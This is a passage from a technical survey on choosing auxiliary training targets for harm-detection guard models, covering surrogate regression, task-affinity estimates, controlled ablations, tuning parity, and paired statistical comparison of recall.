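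### Surrogate models

A surrogate model predicts the result of a training run from the list of tasks included. *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (2023) trains models on random subsets of the candidates and fits a linear regression:

predicted score = c + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if candidate i is in the subset and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is its estimated effect. If c is a recall of 60% and the weights are +1.5 points for refusal and −0.5 points for severity, the predicted recall is 61.5% with refusal alone and 61% with both. The developer keeps the candidates whose weights exceed a chosen threshold. The number of runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

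The regression is efficient because it uses every run to estimate every candidate's effect. Suppose recall varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a developer includes each of ten candidates in half of 24 runs, in balanced combinations. Each weight then has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing the candidates one at a time with the same precision would take 132 runs, 12 for the baseline and 12 for each candidate.

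A surrogate can also predict recall at a 1% false-positive rate directly, whereas affinity and gradient similarity depend on the average loss. Its main weakness is the assumption that the effects of different targets add up. Two targets that carry the same information might each help alone but help no more when used together.

### Newer estimates for language models

Fine-tuning a language model on two tasks together often gives worse results than training on each separately. In *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on all 45 pairs of ten language tasks. Joint training did worse on 20 pairs when all parameters were trainable. This rose to 27 with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and to 33 with QLoRA, which also compresses the original model. An auxiliary target that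 works with full fine-tuning could therefore fail when the same detector is trained with LoRA or QLoRA.

Li and colleagues also estimated the results of fine-tuning without doing it. LoRA changes a model so little that a linear approximation around the original works well. They computed each example's gradient once, then solved a small regression problem for every subset of tasks. The estimates were within 5% of the true losses and took 105 times less computation. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) had already used gradients to speed up such estimates. A 5% error may still be too large for harm detection, where an auxiliary label often has a smaller effect than that.

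The most careful recent test is Siboni and Rostami's *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026). They generated eight types of question from the same scientific papers and fine-tuned language models on different mixtures of 6,000 examples each. They then fitted a linear surrogate model to estimate how each type affected accuracy on another type that was absent from training. Replacing an average type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-step questions by 5.3 points, while adding multi-step questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points.

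No symmetric measure of similarity can represent such a result. On the two hardest types of question about these papers, mixtures chosen by similarity scored 3 to 16 points lower than those chosen by the surrogate. Siboni and Rostami also recorded their predictions before running the main tests. These were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 6.2 for predicting that the choice of mixture makes no difference. For the largest model, 24 runs achieved 96% of the gain found with the full set.

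This study found similar effects across model sizes, which Standley and colleagues did not. Correlations between its largest model and four smaller ones ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. A developer might therefore be able to choose auxiliary targets on a small guard model and use them on a larger one. The effects were much less similar on a second collection of texts. A harm detector also usually has many training examples for its main target, so an auxiliary target would have less to add than in this study, where the main target had none.

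*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) used a larger set of tasks. The researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 309 tasks and tested every adapter on every task. They ran these tests on one model and reused the resulting mixture for two others. The scores measure how well training on one task transfers to another, but in the image study, transfer did not predict the benefit of joint training.

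No published study appears to have used any of these selection methods on a harm detector. In the closest work in hate-speech detection, Awal and colleagues found that different datasets needed different combinations of auxiliary tasks. On one dataset, a single task, identifying the victim, worked about as well as all the auxiliary tasks together. They left automatic selection to future work. For a small guard model with up to ten candidate tasks, a surrogate fitted to a few dozen runs looks most practical.

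### Isolating the effect of the auxiliary label

An auxiliary dataset often brings new texts as well as new labels. To separate their effects, a developer can train four versions of the same detector:

| Version | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original | Main |
| B | Original and extra | Main, with weak main labels on the extra texts |
| C | Same as B | Same as B, plus the true auxiliary labels |
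| D | Same as B | Same as B, plus shuffled auxiliary labels |

The difference between B and A is the effect of the extra texts and their weak labels, and the difference between C and B is the effect of adding the auxiliary target. Comparing C with D is Caruana's check on whether the content of the auxiliary labels matters. If the auxiliary labels describe the original texts, there are no extra texts, so A and B are the same detector.

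Suppose recall is 60% for A, 65% for B, 66% for C and 63% for D. A developer who trained only A and C would attribute the whole 6-point gain to the auxiliary label, although 5 of those points come from the extra texts. C should also beat A, since B could be easy to beat if its weak labels are poor.

If a large language model supplies the auxiliary labels, it should also supply the weak main labels in B. Otherwise, C could improve simply by learning from a more capable model. WildGuard's extra texts were requests without replies, so they had no responses to label. A developer would first have to generate replies and label them, or accept a less exact control.

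A test of an auxiliary target needs a single-task baseline as well as a comparison with shuffled labels, because training on shuffled labels can harm the main task. *Leveraging Turn-taking Dynamics for Intent Recognition in Multi-party Conversations* (2026) used a measure of turn-taking as the auxiliary target. Shuffling it lowered F1 on the main task by 0.3 to 8.8 points across all six combinations of model and dataset. But for two of the three models, the shuffled version also scored below the single-task baseline. For those models, part of the difference arose because the shuffled labels hurt performance, not because the true ones helped.

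The usual shuffle across all texts is especially misleading for harm categories because it would label some harmless recipes "weapons" and some bomb instructions "benign", contradicting the main label. Shuffling the categories only among harmful texts avoids this. If the detector still does as well as it does with the true categories, the distinctions between kinds of harm did not help.

### Matching computation, tuning and number of runs

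The size of the baseline networks can reverse a result. In one experiment by Standley and colleagues, networks trained on four tasks did 10.7% worse than four single-task networks of the same size, but 4.9% better than four that were each a quarter of that size. The second comparison is relevant to someone who needs all four outputs on a fixed computing budget. A developer who wants to improve one main target needs the first comparison, in which the baseline is a full-sized single-task detector.

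Joint and single-task models can also differ in training length. Bingel and Søgaard trained their joint models for 50,000 steps and their single-task models for 25,000, so that each main task got about the same number of steps. The shared layers still got twice as many updates in the joint models. Giving every version the same compute limit and choosing the best stopping point on validation data would prevent the effect of longer training from being mistaken for a benefit of the auxiliary labels.

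The weight of the auxiliary loss needs tuning because a useful target can look useless at the wrong weight. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) derives the main task's error for a simple linear model. If both sets of labels are equally noisy, the error relative to training on the main task alone is approximately

1 − ρ²β(1 − β)/(1 + β),

where ρ is the correlation between the tasks and β is the auxiliary weight, with the main weight set to 1. The best weight is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With ρ = 0.8, this weight lowers the error by 11%, equal weights leave it unchanged, and a weight of 2 raises it by 43%. If the two sets of labels have different amounts of noise, the best weight changes and can exceed 1. These values may not hold for a large guard model, but they show why testing only equal weights is risky.

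The single-task detector needs as much tuning as the multi-task detectors. Xin and colleagues found that a poorly tuned baseline can make multi-task training look better than it is. If a developer tries five learning rates with each of five auxiliary weights, the baseline should also get 25 attempts, perhaps with different learning rates and protections against overfitting.

After choosing the settings, the developer should train each version several times with new random seeds. If recall varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, five runs per version give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 points for the difference in mean recall between two versions, and ten runs give about ±0.9. An experiment with three runs per version will rarely detect a one-point gain.

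It can also be useful to compare joint training with training on the auxiliary target first and the main target afterwards. *Joint Modelling of Emotion and Abusive Language Detection* (2020) makes this comparison using emotion labels. If training in sequence works just as well, the auxiliary labels are useful but joint training is unnecessary.

### A paired comparison of recall

Two detectors should be compared on the same test cases, since a reply that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose a developer sets each detector's threshold on a separate collection of harmless replies, so that 1% of them raise an alarm. The detectors then judge 400 harmful replies:

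| | Single-task catches it | Single-task misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task catches it | 220 | 36 |
| Multi-task misses it | 20 | 124 |

Recall is 256/400, or 64%, for the multi-task detector and 240/400, or 60%, for the single-task one. Only the 56 replies on which they disagree affect the difference. If b and c are the two disagreement counts and n is the number of harmful replies, the standard error of the difference is

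√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(56 − 16²/400) / 400 = 1.9 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.86, or from 0.4 to 7.6 points. This is evidence that the multi-task detector has higher recall, but the gain could be negligible. Treating the two recalls as if they came from separate test sets would give an interval from −2.7 to 10.7 points, which includes zero, so a reader would miss the evidence of a gain.

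This calculation treats the thresholds as exact. With 2,000 harmless replies, only 20 determine each threshold, and the true false-positive rate could easily be 0.6% or 1.4%. If recall rises by 10 points between false-positive rates of 1% and 2%, an error of 0.2 points in the rate changes recall by about 2 points. A bootstrap includes this uncertainty:

1. Draw a new sample of harmless replies, with replacement, and reset both thresholds to a false-positive rate of 1%.
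2. Draw a new sample of harmful replies, with replacement, and calculate the difference in recall.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, using the same sampled replies for both detectors each time.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Martínez Alonso and Plank also used 10,000 repetitions to test differences in F1. For agents or long conversations, the developer should sample whole runs or conversations, because the steps within each are related.

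The interval still covers only one pair of trained detectors. Suppose the developer trains five pairs and finds differences of 4, 1.5, −0.5, 3 and 2 points. The average gain is 2 points, half the gain from the first pair alone. The 95% interval for new training runs judged on the same test set is −0.1 to 4.1 points.

A larger test set would also help. If the detectors disagree on 14% of harmful replies, as in this example, narrowing the interval for one pair to ±2 points takes about 1,300 harmful replies, compared with the 282 in WildGuard's test set.

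The more candidate targets a developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to help by chance. The developer should therefore select a candidate on validation data and use the final test set only once, to compare that candidate with the baseline.

### Labelling cost and shared errors

The time needed to add an auxiliary label depends mainly on whether someone has to reread the text. Suppose an annotator takes 60 seconds to read an exchange and 10 seconds to answer each question. In 100 hours, the annotator could give 5,143 exchanges a main label, or give 4,500 exchanges both a main and an auxiliary label, which is 643 fewer main labels. If the annotator had to reread each exchange to add the second label, only 2,571 exchanges would get both. A developer who pays for annotation should compare detectors trained on the same labelling budget as well as on the same texts.

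Some labels are harder to obtain because they require more detail. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on 467,273 examples with up to six kinds of label. Only 108,702 of the examples (23%) have labels that mark particular words, because good data for finding personal information are scarce.

Language models make labelling cheaper, but their mistakes can overlap with those in the main label. For *GLiGuard*, GPT-4.1 categorised only the texts already labelled unsafe, which saved money but left no way to correct a wrong safety label. A harmless text mislabelled as unsafe also got a harm category, so the auxiliary target reinforced the mistake. The paper describes the original safety labels as human-annotated, but GPT-4 had labelled most of those texts for WildGuard, and the two related models may make some of the same mistakes.

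An annotator who labels texts without seeing the main label can expose such errors. Suppose 80 of 1,000 texts labelled unsafe are actually harmless. If a second annotator judges all 1,000 independently and is right 90% of the time, it will call 72 of the 80 harmless, along with 92 of the 920 harmful texts. A person who reviews these 164 disagreements would find the 72 errors. This takes more work than GLiGuard's method because the annotator has to consider whether each text is harmful. It also depends on the two annotators making independent errors, which is unlikely when similar models supply both labels.

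Shared errors are most misleading when they also appear in the test labels. If the same language model labels both the auxiliary training data and the test replies, a multi-task detector can score higher by learning that model's mistakes. Having people label the test set carefully, without seeing any model's labels, prevents this.
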